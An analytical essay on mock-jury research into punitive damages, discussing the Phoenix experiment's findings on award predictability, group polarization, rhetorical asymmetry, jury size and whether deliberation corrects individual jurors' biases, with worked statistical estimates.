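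By 2000, Schkade and colleagues attributed the higher dollar awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that people arguing for a higher award have an advantage over those arguing for a lower one. They kept the finding that ratings moved in both directions, but no longer treated the dollar awards as an example of the same pattern.

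## Does discussion make awards more predictable?

Schkade and colleagues concluded in 2000 that discussion makes dollar awards, which are already erratic, more so. Awards can rise without becoming harder to predict. If discussion multiplied every jury's award by four, a lawyer could multiply the forecast by four too. Discussion might even have made juries' awards more alike, if jurors with unusual views had given way to the others.

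### One jury as a forecast of another

"Predictable" can mean several things. Researchers who work with court records ask whether the facts of a case, such as the compensatory award, predict the punitive award. A company wants to know how much it will probably have to pay if something goes wrong. In the Phoenix experiment, Schkade and colleagues mainly asked how well one jury's verdict predicts another's on an identical case.

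To measure predictability, the researchers used a computer to create 60 sets of 15 verdicts, picking one jury at random for each of the 15 cases in each set. They then compared every pair of sets. The typical correlation was .69 for punishment ratings and only .24 for dollar awards. One set's dollar awards correlated more strongly with another set's punishment ratings (.33) than with its dollar awards.

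Squaring .24 gives the share of the variation in one set of awards that a simple forecast from another set would capture, about 6 percent. The 1999 paper attributes this 6 percent to differences between the cases and calls the other 94 percent random noise. That overstates the noise, since the paper's direct estimate of the share due to the cases is 10 percent. The 94 percent figure also depends on using raw dollars, where a few very large awards account for most of the variance. On a logarithmic scale, differences between the cases accounted for 54 percent of the variance in jury awards, about the same as for jury ratings (53 percent).

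Juries that chose the same punishment rating still awarded very different amounts. Ninety juries chose a rating of 4, "substantial" punishment. The middle 80 percent of their awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, and one of these juries awarded $100 million.

### Dollar gaps and ratios

These figures show that deliberating juries' dollar awards were unpredictable, but not whether discussion was the cause. Comparing the juries with single jurors is one way to find out. The table gives the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which leaves out the lowest and highest tenths of awards.

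| Case | Individuals | High ÷ low | Juries | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds (molten sulphur) | $150,000 to $15 million | 100 | $1 million to $50 million | 50 |
| West (faulty wheelchair lift) | $2,000 to $3 million | 1,500 | $250,000 to $5 million | 20 |
| Nelson (defective boat sinks) | $25,000 to $5 million | 200 | $200,000 to $20 million | 100 |

The dollar gap between a high award and a low one was wider for juries than for individuals in all three cases. In Nelson, it grew from about $5 million to almost $20 million. But the ratio of the high award to the low one was smaller for juries in all three. The ratio was also smaller for juries in the other four cases where it can be calculated, which are those where the 10th percentile for individuals was above zero.

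*Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* (1999) concludes that they are not, but this depends on measuring predictability in dollars. When measured by ratios, a jury's award was easier to predict than a single juror's. The dollar measure may well matter more to a company that has to set money aside.

A single juror is also too easy a standard, because pooling six opinions should cancel out some of the differences between people even without discussion. To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers had to compare each jury's verdict with that of a statistical jury, the median of the same six members' private amounts.

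### The lawyer's forecast

The researchers made this comparison in their second working paper, in 2000. Suppose a lawyer correctly forecasts that the median award in a case will be $2 million. The client also wants to know how far a particular jury's award might be from that figure.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical juries | $0.69 million | $2 million | $8.22 million |
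| Deliberating juries | $0.30 million | $2 million | $15.48 million |

The ranges come from multipliers that the researchers estimated from the Phoenix verdicts. For deliberating juries, the 90th percentile was 7.74 times the median, and the median was 6.61 times the 10th percentile. For statistical juries, the figures were 4.11 and 2.88. The 90th percentile was therefore about 51 times the 10th for deliberating juries and about 12 times the 10th for statistical juries. The paper swaps the labels of its upward and downward multipliers between passages, but the dollar amounts make clear which is which.

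Comparing ratios removes the effect of the general rise in awards. Suppose three juries would have awarded $500,000, $1 million and $4 million without discussion, and discussion multiplies each amount by four, to $2 million, $4 million and $16 million. The gap between the highest and the lowest grows from $3.5 million to $14 million, but the highest is still eight times the lowest. If discussion had only raised all awards in the same proportion, both kinds of jury would have had the same multipliers.

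In 1999, Schkade and colleagues had instead attributed the greater spread of jury awards mostly to the higher level of those awards, and relatively little to random effects of discussion. Across all the cases, the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was $14.1 million for jury awards and $2.7 million for the medians of the jurors' private amounts. Their evidence was that the standard deviation rose with the average award from case to case, along essentially the same line for individuals and juries.

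That result is only partly reassuring, because verdicts that pool six people's views should vary less than single jurors' awards with the same average, so the juries should have fallen below the line. The comparison with statistical juries in the 2000 paper is a better test, and it shows that the rise in awards does not explain all of the extra spread.

Discussion may have widened the ratios systematically rather than randomly, by multiplying the awards of juries that started high by more than those of juries that started low. Each jury's award would then be fairly predictable from its members' initial views, even though juries hearing the same case would end up further apart. The distinction matters for explaining the effect, but it doesn't help the lawyer, who cannot find out what the jurors privately think before they discuss the case.

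The true range may be wider than the one in the lawyer's table. The experiment fixed the compensation, whereas real juries often set it themselves and then use it as a starting point for the punitive award. The researchers noted in 1999 that differences in compensation could therefore add to differences in punitive damages.

### How many jurors is a deliberating jury worth?

Another measure of the loss is the number of people whose pooled judgments, without discussion, would vary as much as the awards of six people who deliberate. Schkade and colleagues did not calculate this number, so the estimate that follows is rough arithmetic from their published multipliers.

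When independent judgments are averaged, the spread of the average falls with the square root of their number, so the average of four people varies half as much as one person's judgment. Dollar awards differ by multiples, so the calculation has to use logarithms:

1. For deliberating juries, the ratio of high to low is 7.74 × 6.61, or about 51. Its base-10 logarithm is 1.71.
2. For statistical juries, the ratio is 4.11 × 2.88, or about 12. Its logarithm is 1.07.
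3. The spread of the deliberating juries is therefore about 1.59 times as large.
4. For spread to be 1.59 times as large, the number of jurors must be smaller by a factor of 1.59², or about 2.5. Six divided by 2.5 is 2.4.

By this measure, an award from six deliberating jurors was about as predictable as one made by pooling the private amounts of two or three people. The equivalent is 2.9 people using only the upward multipliers and 1.9 using only the downward ones.

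The estimate assumes that the square-root rule, which is exact for averages, also works well enough for medians of six. It also assumes that the private amounts were independent, which isn't quite true of the jurors who had already discussed the case to agree on a rating. If that discussion had made jurors on the same jury more alike, the statistical juries contained less than six people's worth of independent opinion, and the estimate of two or three is too high.

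Other figures from the 1999 paper support the same conclusion. On the logarithmic scale, differences between the cases explained 31 percent of the variance in individual awards and 54 percent in jury awards. If r is the share explained for one person's awards, the share for the average of n independent people's awards is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). With r at .31, averaging six people's awards should raise the share to about 73 percent, but the juries' 54 percent is what averaging only about 2.6 people's awards would produce. Even the 54 percent may overstate the juries' consistency, because discussion raised awards most in the severe cases, which widened the differences between cases.

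Schkade and colleagues cite a similar finding from other research on groups. In work by Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie, the errors of group judgments varied more than the errors of the average of the members' judgments.

### Punishment ratings

The researchers reported in 2000 that discussion made punishment ratings neither more nor less predictable. This fits their view that the dollar scale causes most of the unpredictability in awards. But discussion also moved the ratings of severe and mild cases further apart, so predictability could have stayed the same even if juries disagreed somewhat more about each case.

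The 1999 figures give some reason for caution about this finding. Differences between the cases accounted for 34 percent of the variance in individual ratings and 53 percent in jury ratings. By the same formula, averaging six independent ratings should have raised the share to about 76 percent. The share for the actual statistical juries may have been lower, since many of the private ratings also came after a first discussion. Still, deliberating juries seem to have gained less from having six members than they could have, even on a scale with fixed ends and labels.

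### Larger juries

The psychologist and law professor Michael Saks has long argued that larger juries are more predictable. Saks (1996), in *Smaller the Jury, the Greater the Unpredictability*, criticized the U.S. Supreme Court for treating smaller juries as harmless. He reasons that small samples of a community differ from one another more than large ones do, so the verdicts of small juries should vary more too. Smith and Saks (2008), in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, calculate that a minority making up 10 percent of the population would have at least one member on 72 percent of twelve-person juries but only 47 percent of six-person juries.

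They also draw on a statistical review by Saks and Mollie Marti that combined 17 studies covering 2,061 juries. About half of the studies used real juries. The review's strongest finding was that larger juries were more likely to include members of minorities, which supports the argument about who sits on a jury. An experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens provides more direct evidence about awards. They assigned 567 people eligible for jury service to juries of six or twelve and showed them a videotaped civil trial. Punitive awards varied more among the six-person juries. The twelve-person juries also deliberated longer, recalled more of the relevant evidence and relied less on irrelevant evidence.

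*Better by the Dozen* (2020), an essay urging federal judges to return to twelve-person civil juries, reports that six-person juries are four times as likely as twelve-person juries to return an extremely high or low award. It explains that one juror with extreme views has more influence in a smaller group. The fourfold figure is plausible. If the logarithms of awards follow a bell curve, and halving the jury widens their spread by a factor of the square root of two, six-person juries' awards would fall more than two of the larger juries' standard deviations from the mean about three and a half times as often.

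The essay also points out that none of the ten largest federal civil jury awards of 2019 came from a twelve-person jury, although it does not claim that any of those cases was wrongly decided. This is weak evidence about the effect of jury size, because only about 12 percent of the 1,831 trials in the essay's sample from 2016 to 2018 began with twelve or more jurors. At that rate, ten trials picked at random would include no jury that large about a quarter of the time.

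Saks's argument is compatible with the Phoenix results because Saks compares deliberating juries of different sizes, while the Phoenix researchers compared deliberation with taking the median of the same six people's private views. A deliberating jury of twelve can be more predictable than one of six, even if both are less predictable than such a median. Schkade and colleagues acknowledged in 1999 that their study had no bearing on the choice between six and twelve jurors.

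In 2000 they nevertheless estimated how variable twelve-person juries would be, by dividing the ratios to the median by the square root of two. This is a mistake, because the square-root rule applies to the logarithms of the ratios. If the 90th percentile were 1.2 times the median, for example, dividing by 1.41 would give 0.85, which would put the "high" award below the median. The correct method gives a narrower range for the lawyer's $2 million case:

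| Deliberating jury | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Six jurors, as estimated from the experiment | $0.30 million | $15.48 million |
| Twelve jurors, dividing the ratios | $0.43 million | $10.95 million |
| Twelve jurors, dividing the logarithms | $0.53 million | $8.50 million |
| Eight jurors, adjusting the logarithms | $0.39 million | $11.77 million |

The row for eight jurors matters in practice because 61 percent of the trials in the *Better by the Dozen* sample began with eight. Pooling the private amounts of six people gave a range of $0.69 million to $8.22 million. Even with the correction, awards from twelve people who deliberate would be slightly less predictable than that.

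All the projections for larger juries assume that each additional juror contributes as much independent judgment as the first six did. Robert MacCoun, a psychologist who studies juries, found Saks's sampling argument plausible but warned that a jury only imperfectly resembles a random sample and that the idea needed more rigorous testing. Smith and Saks note that talkative members take up an even larger share of the discussion in larger juries. If those members have most of the influence on the amount, doubling the size of a jury would reduce the spread by less than the square-root rule predicts.

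## Why do awards rise in discussion?

Schkade and colleagues gave two explanations, group polarization and rhetorical asymmetry. Jurors may also have averaged their figures, or a few stubborn members may have held out for more. Any explanation has to fit several results. Non-zero awards usually rose in mild cases as well as severe ones, while punishment ratings in mild cases fell. Juries followed their majority on whether to award anything, and about one verdict in five matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had written down.

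### Rhetorical asymmetry

If there is a rhetorical asymmetry, jurors who want a higher award have an advantage in argument whatever the facts of the case. *Some Effects of Moral Indignation on Law* (Sunstein, 2009) traces this advantage to social norms and suggests that it also exists outside courtrooms. Sunstein writes that in familiar times and places, it is easier to argue for stiffer sentences for drug offenders than for lighter ones, and for tax cuts than for tax increases.

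The researchers tested the idea on 87 law students at the University of Chicago. Fifty-five percent thought it would be harder to argue for a lower award, 15 percent thought it would be harder to argue for a higher one, and 30 percent saw no difference. Among those who expected a difference, almost four in five thought arguing for the lower award would be harder, a split that would very rarely occur if the students were guessing.

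The test shows what law students expected of a hypothetical discussion, not what the jurors in Phoenix said to one another. The students' answers also leave open what "harder" means. Jurors who want a low award may have good reasons but keep quiet because they don't want to seem indifferent to an injured child, or they may speak up and lose because they can't think of much to say.

If it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one, that would explain why dollar awards rose in mild cases as well as severe ones. But this advantage would have to apply mainly to money, because the punishment ratings in mild cases did not rise. This is plausible, because a juror can object that $50,000 means nothing to a company that makes $100 million a year, and can make much the same objection to $500,000. The company's wealth is a weaker reason to change a rating from "mild" to "substantial". Participants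 in Austin likewise awarded more against larger companies without rating them as deserving more severe punishment.

If jurors who wanted a high award prevailed this way, their advantage came partly from the information about the company's profits in the case materials, and it might disappear against a defendant with little money. The omission that Vidmar criticized may also have helped them, since jurors who wanted a low award had no figure from the defense to cite.

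The decision whether to punish is harder to explain, because a minority that wanted punishment almost never won over the others. Any advantage held by jurors who favored higher awards seems to have mattered only after the jury had decided to award something. This may be because the evidence gave jurors plenty to discuss about whether the company had behaved badly, but very little about whether it should pay $1 million or $4 million.

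Sunstein speculates that the advantage of arguing for a higher award is greatest when jurors see no tradeoff, or when one side can appeal to a core value such as protecting human life. Every Phoenix case involved a physical injury and a profitable company as the defendant. He suggests that the advantage might shrink or vanish if jurors believed a large award would hurt innocent employees or customers, but says the subject needs much more research.

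### Averages and high outliers

A simpler explanation is that jurors average their figures, which requires no persuasion. If they settle on the mean, a few large private amounts will pull the verdict above the median. Schkade and colleagues found that the mean was above the median in 91 percent of the juries, so averaging would have raised most awards.

However, 64 percent of the non-zero awards were higher than even the mean. If juries had been averaging, with some rounding and error in both directions, about half would have exceeded it. The mean also predicted the verdicts poorly, accounting for 4 percent of their variance, compared with 26 percent for the median. In another mock-jury study, which Schkade and colleagues cite, Shari Diamond and Jonathan Casper found that juries awarded 26 percent more than the mean individual award.

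The mean predicts badly partly because it gives an extreme juror the same weight in every jury. In the earlier example, the six jurors' mean was about $3.5 million because one of them wrote $20 million. That mean is 14 times the award if the others ignore that juror and settle on $250,000, but less than a fifth of the award if they give in and agree to $20 million. Averaging the logarithms of the amounts would reduce this problem, but when amounts are this skewed the result is usually much closer to the median, so it would leave most of the rise unexplained.

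The mean predicts verdicts poorly, which is evidence against averaging, but high outliers may still influence the verdict. A juror who names $20 million may make $2 million sound moderate, much as a plaintiff's request can. The other jurors could move a long way toward that figure in one jury and hardly at all in another, and the mean would predict neither verdict well.

In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) gives three juries from the raw data as extreme examples of the severity shift. The table adds the median and mean of the amounts he lists.

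| Private amounts | Median | Mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000, $300,000, $2 million, $10 million, $10 million, $10 million | $6 million | $5.4 million | $15 million |
| $200,000, $500,000, $2 million, $5 million, $10 million | $2 million | $3.5 million | $50 million |
| $2 million, $2 million, $2.5 million, $50 million, $100 million | $2.5 million | $31.3 million | $100 million |

Sunstein lists only five amounts each for the second and third juries. Nearly all the juries had six members, so each list may be missing a figure.

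The third jury could have deferred to its highest member. That doesn't explain the first two juries' awards, because no compromise between $200,000 and $10 million produces $15 million or $50 million. In the first jury, the mean was below the median, so averaging would have lowered the award.

Sunstein also reports that juries whose members disagreed widely beforehand did not shift more or less than juries whose members roughly agreed. This is evidence against outliers as the main cause, since an extreme juror should have more effect when the other jurors' amounts are far from his or her own. But Sunstein describes the result only in general terms. If the researchers measured the shift by rank, as the DSM does, a divided jury could have moved much further in dollars than one that roughly agreed, without passing any more of its members' amounts.

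### Choice shifts and group polarization

Until 1961, most people assumed that committees and boards would compromise and so avoid risks. James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the opposite in experiments for his master's thesis. In one problem, a person was considering a job at a new company that might fail. Participants chose the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would advise taking the job, first alone and then as a group. The groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average. (Schkade and colleagues describe the participants as estimating the company's chances, but the standard version of this task asks what chances they would accept.)

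Psychologists called this the risky shift, until later experiments found that groups could also become more cautious. Discussion moved groups further in the direction their members already leaned, whether toward risk or caution, and the shift was larger when the initial leaning was stronger.

Researchers found similar shifts in attitudes unrelated to risk. In France, discussion made people more critical of the United States and its motives for giving economic aid. Moderately feminist women became more feminist after discussion. In one experiment, white Americans inclined toward racial prejudice became less willing to blame white racism for the conditions of African-Americans in cities, while those not inclined toward prejudice became more willing. David Myers and Martin Kaplan found polarization in simulated juries that judged guilt.

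Psychologists have two main explanations. One, the persuasive-arguments theory, is that people change their minds because they hear reasons that are new to them. Suppose each of six jurors arrives with two reasons for severe punishment and one for mild punishment. If the severe reasons are all different but everyone has thought of the same mild one, a full discussion leaves each juror with twelve reasons for severe punishment and one for mild. All six may then want a harsher punishment than any of them wanted at the start. The theory also predicts that a convincing new argument against the group's initial leaning will make the group more moderate, and there is evidence that this happens.

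The other explanation, social comparison, is that people want to compare well with those around them. Someone may want to be a little bolder than average, or a little more concerned about injured children, but can't know the average until others reveal their positions. A juror who thought $1 million was a severe award may find that it is ordinary in this group and raise it. This differs from conformity, which would only move people to the average. In an experiment by Myers, people shifted their positions after learning what others thought, without any discussion, so arguments cannot be the whole explanation.

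In a 1986 meta-analysis, a statistical review of polarization experiments, Daniel Isenberg found support for both mechanisms and concluded that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. A third possibility, mentioned in the 1999 paper, is that hearing similar opinions makes people more confident and therefore more willing to take an extreme position.

Polarization fits the punishment ratings well. According to Sunstein, juries gave verdicts above their median member's rating when that rating was 4 or more on the scale from 0 to 8, and below it when the rating was less than 4. Unlike averaging, polarization can also explain awards higher than the amount any member privately chose, and it is consistent with the finding that such awards were more common among juries that already wanted severe punishment.

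The smaller non-zero awards remain a problem for polarization because most of them rose. Polarization could account for this if anyone who writes an amount above zero already leans toward punishing the company. That would also explain why juries with a majority for zero stayed there. But the rating scale also has a zero, which means no punishment, so by the same reasoning ratings of 1, 2 and 3 should have risen too. Juries that started at those ratings tended to move down.

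Polarization and rhetorical asymmetry may have operated together. In severe cases, both would push awards up. In mild cases, polarization would push awards down while rhetorical asymmetry pushed them up, leaving only a small increase. The averages roughly fit this pattern, but nobody measured the strength of either effect separately, so the same explanation could also account for no rise or a fall in mild cases.

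Persuasive arguments should change jurors' private views, while pressure to agree could raise the verdict without changing them. A juror who wrote $500,000 and then agreed to $2 million may have found the others' arguments convincing, or may still have preferred $500,000 and given in because the 30 minutes were nearly over. A new private judgment on the same scale after the discussion would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not ask for one.

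### Leniency in criminal juries

Criminal mock juries, by contrast, tend to become more lenient after discussion. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, combined earlier experiments and found that groups of jurors who favored acquittal were reliably more influential than equally large groups who favored conviction. They suspected the cause was the rule that jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. Under that rule, jurors arguing for acquittal need only one reasonable doubt that the other side can't remove.

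Their first experiment tested whether the effect was limited to college students, who often serve as mock jurors. They formed four-person groups, with two members favoring conviction and two favoring acquittal, and compared students with people from the community. The advantage for acquittal was about the same size in both populations.

In the second experiment, some participants received the reasonable-doubt instruction and others received the usual civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, which requires that a claim be more likely true than not. The groups again began evenly divided. They favored acquittal under the reasonable-doubt instruction, but neither side had an advantage under the civil standard. Because only the instruction differed, this is good evidence that a legal rule can give one side an advantage in discussion.

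Participants who privately listed arguments for each verdict instead of discussing the case did not become more lenient in their preferences, while those in groups did. Thinking of reasons on both sides was therefore not enough to produce the shift, and something about the exchange with other jurors mattered. This is a reason for caution about the Chicago law-student test, which asked people about an argument without having them take part in one.

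The criminal results make a built-in advantage more believable, but they don't identify its source in punitive damages. Jurors can rely on the standard of proof when they are unsure whether the defendant is responsible, but it doesn't help them decide whether $1 million or $4 million is enough. If jurors who favor a higher award have a similar advantage, it would have to come from something else, such as a social norm or the company's wealth.

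The advantage for acquittal is well established in mock juries, but its size in real criminal juries remains in dispute. A handful of field studies found either no such advantage or an advantage for conviction, but Kerr and MacCoun (2012) argue in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* that the way researchers coded the data in those studies may have introduced a bias.

### The unanimity rule

The Phoenix juries had to be unanimous. If jurors who wanted very large awards were more stubborn than the rest, the others might have raised the award just to reach a verdict. Juries did fail to agree on dollar amounts about twice as often as on ratings.

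In 1999, Schkade and colleagues considered holdouts an unlikely explanation for two reasons. One was the number of verdicts that matched or exceeded the highest amount any juror had privately favored. Holdouts cannot easily explain awards above that amount, since no juror had asked for so much. But a successful holdout would produce an award that exactly matched it, and the researchers counted both kinds of verdict together.

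The researchers also noted that earlier research had found polarization whether or not groups had to reach a decision, so a unanimity rule is not necessary for a shift. But this does not show how much the rule contributed to the shift in dollar awards. Dollar awards have no upper limit, so a determined juror has far more room to pull the others upward than on a rating scale. The researchers acknowledged that the results might have been somewhat different without the rule.

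The unanimity rule also gives a veto to jurors who want low awards. Unanimity alone would therefore raise awards in most juries only if jurors who want high awards gave in less often than those who want low ones. That could happen if people who feel strongly about punishment are also more stubborn, or if low awards are awkward to defend. In the second case, the rule would only amplify a rhetorical asymmetry, the advantage that jurors arguing for higher awards already have.

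Having to agree can also lead jurors to compromise. Parkinson and Baddeley, in *Group Decision-Making*, report that groups in jury-like experiments had a significant tendency to compromise, and that how much they compromised depended partly on how generous the group was overall. Compromise is compatible with an upward shift. Jurors who start at $100,000 and $1 million might settle on $700,000, which is much closer to the higher figure.

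### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Recordings of the discussions would help most in explaining why awards rise. Researchers could count the arguments for higher and lower awards and see how the proposed figure changed after each one. If polarization were the main cause, the arguments in mild cases should mostly favor leniency. If the high side had a rhetorical advantage, its arguments should win more often than equally common arguments from the low side, or the low side should speak less than its share of jurors would suggest. The recordings would also show how often jurors simply averaged their six figures.

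Changes to the case or the procedure would provide other tests. The table gives the most likely result under each explanation.

| Change | Rhetorical asymmetry against companies | Group polarization | Pull of high amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant is a person with the same wealth as the company | Smaller rise, or none | Same rise, if jurors are as eager to punish | Same rise, if private amounts are as skewed |
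| Jurors see each other's amounts but don't talk | Little or no rise | Some rise, from social comparison | Rise |
| Half the jurors start high and half start low | Verdict closer to the high half | Verdict near the middle | Larger rise when the highest amounts are further away |

The bottom row follows from research on polarization, which found that groups drawn equally from two extremes tend to move toward the middle. The first of Sunstein's three juries doesn't fit this pattern. Three of its members wanted $2 million or less and three wanted $10 million, but they agreed on $15 million. Sunstein picked this jury as an extreme case, so it is weak evidence about evenly divided juries in general, but the Phoenix data should contain more such juries that researchers could examine.

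Replacing the company with a wealthy individual would be especially useful, because it would separate hostility to corporations from the argument that a rich defendant can afford more. Making the corporation the plaintiff would also test the norm. If jurors simply favor individuals over companies, discussion should then raise awards less, or even lower them.

Hulbert, Parks and colleagues (1999), in *The Plaintiff Bias in Mock Civil Jury Decision Making*, examined a closely related norm, favoritism toward an individual who sues a corporation. Some six-person mock juries had to reach a decision, others only discussed the case, and other participants judged it alone. As predicted, groups gave higher awards than individuals. The norm affected members' opinions when groups only discussed the case, but not when they had to decide.

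This suggests that a norm against corporations can change jurors' minds even when they do not have to agree, which fits rhetorical asymmetry better than it fits pressure from a unanimity rule. But the groups that had to decide also awarded more than individuals did, although the norm had no such effect on their members' opinions, so something else may have raised their awards. Hulbert and colleagues report comparisons between ways of deliberating and between information presented in tables and in graphs, which do not show whether the rise would disappear if the defendant were a person or the plaintiff a corporation.

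## Does discussion correct the biases of individual jurors?

One argument for having a group decide is that its members can catch each other's mistakes. If one juror misremembers the evidence or dislikes the defendant's face, the other five may object. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed experiments that compared the biases of individuals and groups, and found that neither is less biased in general. Which is less biased depends on the kind of bias, how the group combines its members' views into a decision, and how close the case is.

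The evidence was limited. One review found fewer than 30 studies of 15 biases, and seven of those biases had only one study each. Discussion strengthened biases somewhat more often than it weakened them, but not often enough to be a general rule.

### Bias needs a standard

Kerr and colleagues define a bias as a systematic departure from some standard of good judgment and distinguish three kinds. People may give an answer that differs from the one logic or probability theory requires. They may also use information they should ignore, such as a defendant's looks, or overlook information they should consider, such as how most people behave in the same situation.

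Researchers can detect jurors' use of irrelevant information without knowing the right verdict. They show the same trial to two sets of jurors and change only the defendant's photograph. If one set convicts more often, the photograph must have affected some of the verdicts.

The severity shift is not a bias in any of these senses. Nobody has shown what the right awards in Phoenix would have been, so the increase can't be called an error or a correction.

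Researchers can still test dollar awards for some biases. If two juries hear the same case and one awards more only because the plaintiff's lawyer asked for more, at least one of the awards must be wrong.

### How majority rule changes a bias

To work out how groups affect a bias, Kerr and colleagues used the social decision scheme, a model by the psychologist James Davis. The scheme is a table that gives the probability of each verdict for every way the members could be divided at the start. In the simplest version, the larger side always wins.

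Suppose that each of six jurors independently has a probability p of voting to punish. The probability of exactly k votes to punish is

C(6, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(6 − k)

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of six. The jury punishes if at least four jurors want to, and in half of the cases where they split three to three. With p at 60 percent, four or more jurors favor punishment 54.4 percent of the time and the jury is tied 27.6 percent of the time. The jury's chance of punishing is therefore 54.4 + 13.8, or about 68 percent.

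Suppose an irrelevant fact makes each juror more likely to vote for punishment. The table shows the effect on individual jurors and on six-person juries.

| Juror's chance of voting yes | Jury's chance of voting yes | Bias in jurors | Bias in juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% → 55% | 40.7% → 59.3% | 10 points | 18.6 points |
| 60% → 70% | 68.3% → 83.7% | 10 points | 15.4 points |
| 90% → 95% | 99.1% → 99.9% | 5 points | 0.7 points |
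| 5% → 15% | 0.1% → 2.7% | 10 points | 2.5 points |

In a close case, majority rule makes the bias larger, because a group is more likely than a single person to go the way most people lean. Kerr and colleagues compare this to the 1992 US presidential election, where a lead of 6 percentage points among voters became 37 points in the electoral college. In a lopsided case, the bias almost disappears because the verdict was nearly certain with or without it, not because anyone noticed the bias and objected. An experiment that finds less bias in juries than in individual jurors therefore doesn't show that discussion corrected anyone's thinking.

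Majority rule works the same way when there is a correct answer. If 60 percent of people get a problem right, about 68 percent of six-person groups will, but if only 40 percent of people get it right, only about 32 percent of groups will. *Propagation of Individual Bias Through Group Judgment* (Bottom, Ladha and Miller, 2002) tested this with probability problems. Majority rule combined people's information effectively on some of the problems, but it failed to reduce individual bias on the hardest ones.

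The model can apply even if jurors never take a vote, because the table only summarizes the result of everything that happens in the room, including persuasion and fatigue. The Phoenix juries had to be unanimous, yet they almost always followed their initial majority on whether to award anything.

Dollar amounts are more complicated than yes-or-no decisions, but a bias that all the jurors share is a problem for both. If a lawyer's request doubles every juror's private figure, the median of the six figures also doubles, because pooling cancels only the errors that differ from juror to juror.

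### When the wrong answer is more persuasive

Groups don't always follow their majority. On a simple mathematics problem, one member who finds the solution can often convince everyone else, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". Research by Patrick Laughlin suggests that for this to happen, the members must share the ideas needed to judge an answer and have enough information to find it. Those with the wrong answer must be able to recognize the right one, and whoever has the right one must be able and willing to explain it.

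Under these conditions, discussion can correct an error that most of the group made. But members judge an answer by their existing beliefs, which may be mistaken. Kerr and colleagues cite Galileo's inquisitors, who thought it plainly correct that everything revolved around the earth.

An experiment by Scott Tindale and colleagues shows how a wrong answer can have the advantage over the right one. They gave people problems that invite the conjunction error, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is always wrong, because two things can't both be true more often than either one is. People answered alone and then in groups of four.

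| Members who were right beforehand | Cases | Groups that answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 16 | 63% |
| 3 of 4 | 65 | 42% |
| 2 of 4 | 166 | 31% |
| 1 of 4 | 189 | 27% |
| 0 of 4 | 131 | 10% |

Even when three of the four members had been right, most groups gave the wrong answer. These figures imply that about 66 percent of individual answers were wrong before discussion and about 73 percent of group answers after it. The increase is small, but discussion did not correct the error, and it is a true error because probability theory gives the right answer.

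Timothy McGuire and colleagues found something similar with groups of three who chose between a sure result and a gamble. People tend to prefer the sure result when a question describes the outcomes as gains, and the gamble when it describes them as losses. The description had a very weak effect on individuals but a strong one on groups that talked face to face. Under the loss description, a lone member who wanted to gamble prevailed over the other two in six of eight groups. Under the gain description, a lone member who preferred the sure result prevailed in five of six.

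These numbers are small, but the pattern didn't appear in groups that communicated by computer. The researchers suspected that some arguments sound right when people talk about losses, and others when they talk about gains. If so, discussion strengthened the bias by giving people a chance to make those arguments.

### Irrelevant information in criminal trials

Most experiments that compare individual jurors with deliberating juries concern criminal cases. In one by Robert MacCoun, four-person mock juries judged a defendant who was either attractive or unattractive. Individual jurors were 12 percentage points more likely to convict the unattractive defendant than the attractive one, and for juries the difference was 18 points.

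The defendant's looks may also have affected the discussion itself. Among juries that started evenly divided, all four with an attractive defendant acquitted. Of the ten with an unattractive defendant, three convicted, three acquitted and four couldn't agree. MacCoun and Kerr had found that evenly divided criminal juries usually favor acquittal. Jurors may have been less willing to give an unattractive defendant the benefit of the doubt, but the samples are too small to be sure.

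An experiment by Geoffrey Kramer and colleagues on emotional news coverage before a trial suggests the same thing. Among six-person juries that started out evenly divided and had seen highly emotional coverage, six convicted, four acquitted and eight couldn't agree. Among evenly divided juries that had seen less emotional coverage, none convicted, two acquitted and nine couldn't agree. The simple model leaves out this kind of effect because it assumes that irrelevant information changes jurors' initial votes but not how well each side argues.

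William Thompson and colleagues studied how inadmissible evidence, which jurors are supposed to disregard, affected verdicts. Among individual jurors, 53 percent voted to convict when this evidence favored the prosecution and 38 percent when it favored the defense, a gap of 15 points. Among juries, the figures were 39 and 21 percent, a gap of 18 points. Discussion made the juries more lenient but did not remove the effect of the evidence, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

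The clearest evidence of improvement comes from Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller. They showed mock jurors a reenacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the prosecutor or the defense attorney kept causing delays and behaved obnoxiously. Before discussion, jurors rated the defendant guiltier when his lawyer was the obnoxious one. After ten minutes of discussion in groups of twelve, the lawyer's behavior no longer made a significant difference.

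Kaplan argued that discussion reduces bias because jurors talk mainly about the evidence, knowing they aren't supposed to consider how annoying a lawyer is. Each juror hears new facts and few new irrelevancies, so the irrelevancies count for less. Kerr and colleagues point out that majority rule would also reduce the bias. Majority rule shrinks a bias when most jurors already lean heavily one way, as they did in Kaplan and Miller's study because the evidence was either strong or weak. Both explanations fit the result, but only Kaplan's implies that the jurors reasoned better after talking.

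### Dollar requests and hindsight

Studies of punitive damages often measured jurors who never met as a group. In their 2002 book, Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues describe two experiments in which people eligible for jury service watched a videotaped summary of a lawsuit over environmental damage. The company had already paid compensation, and the researchers varied how much the plaintiffs requested in punitive damages during closing arguments. Higher requests led to much higher awards.

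Awards were also higher when the plaintiffs were local than when they were distant, but the company's location had no reliable effect. The participants set their awards individually. Feigenson notes that many earlier studies also found that arbitrary figures influence awards.

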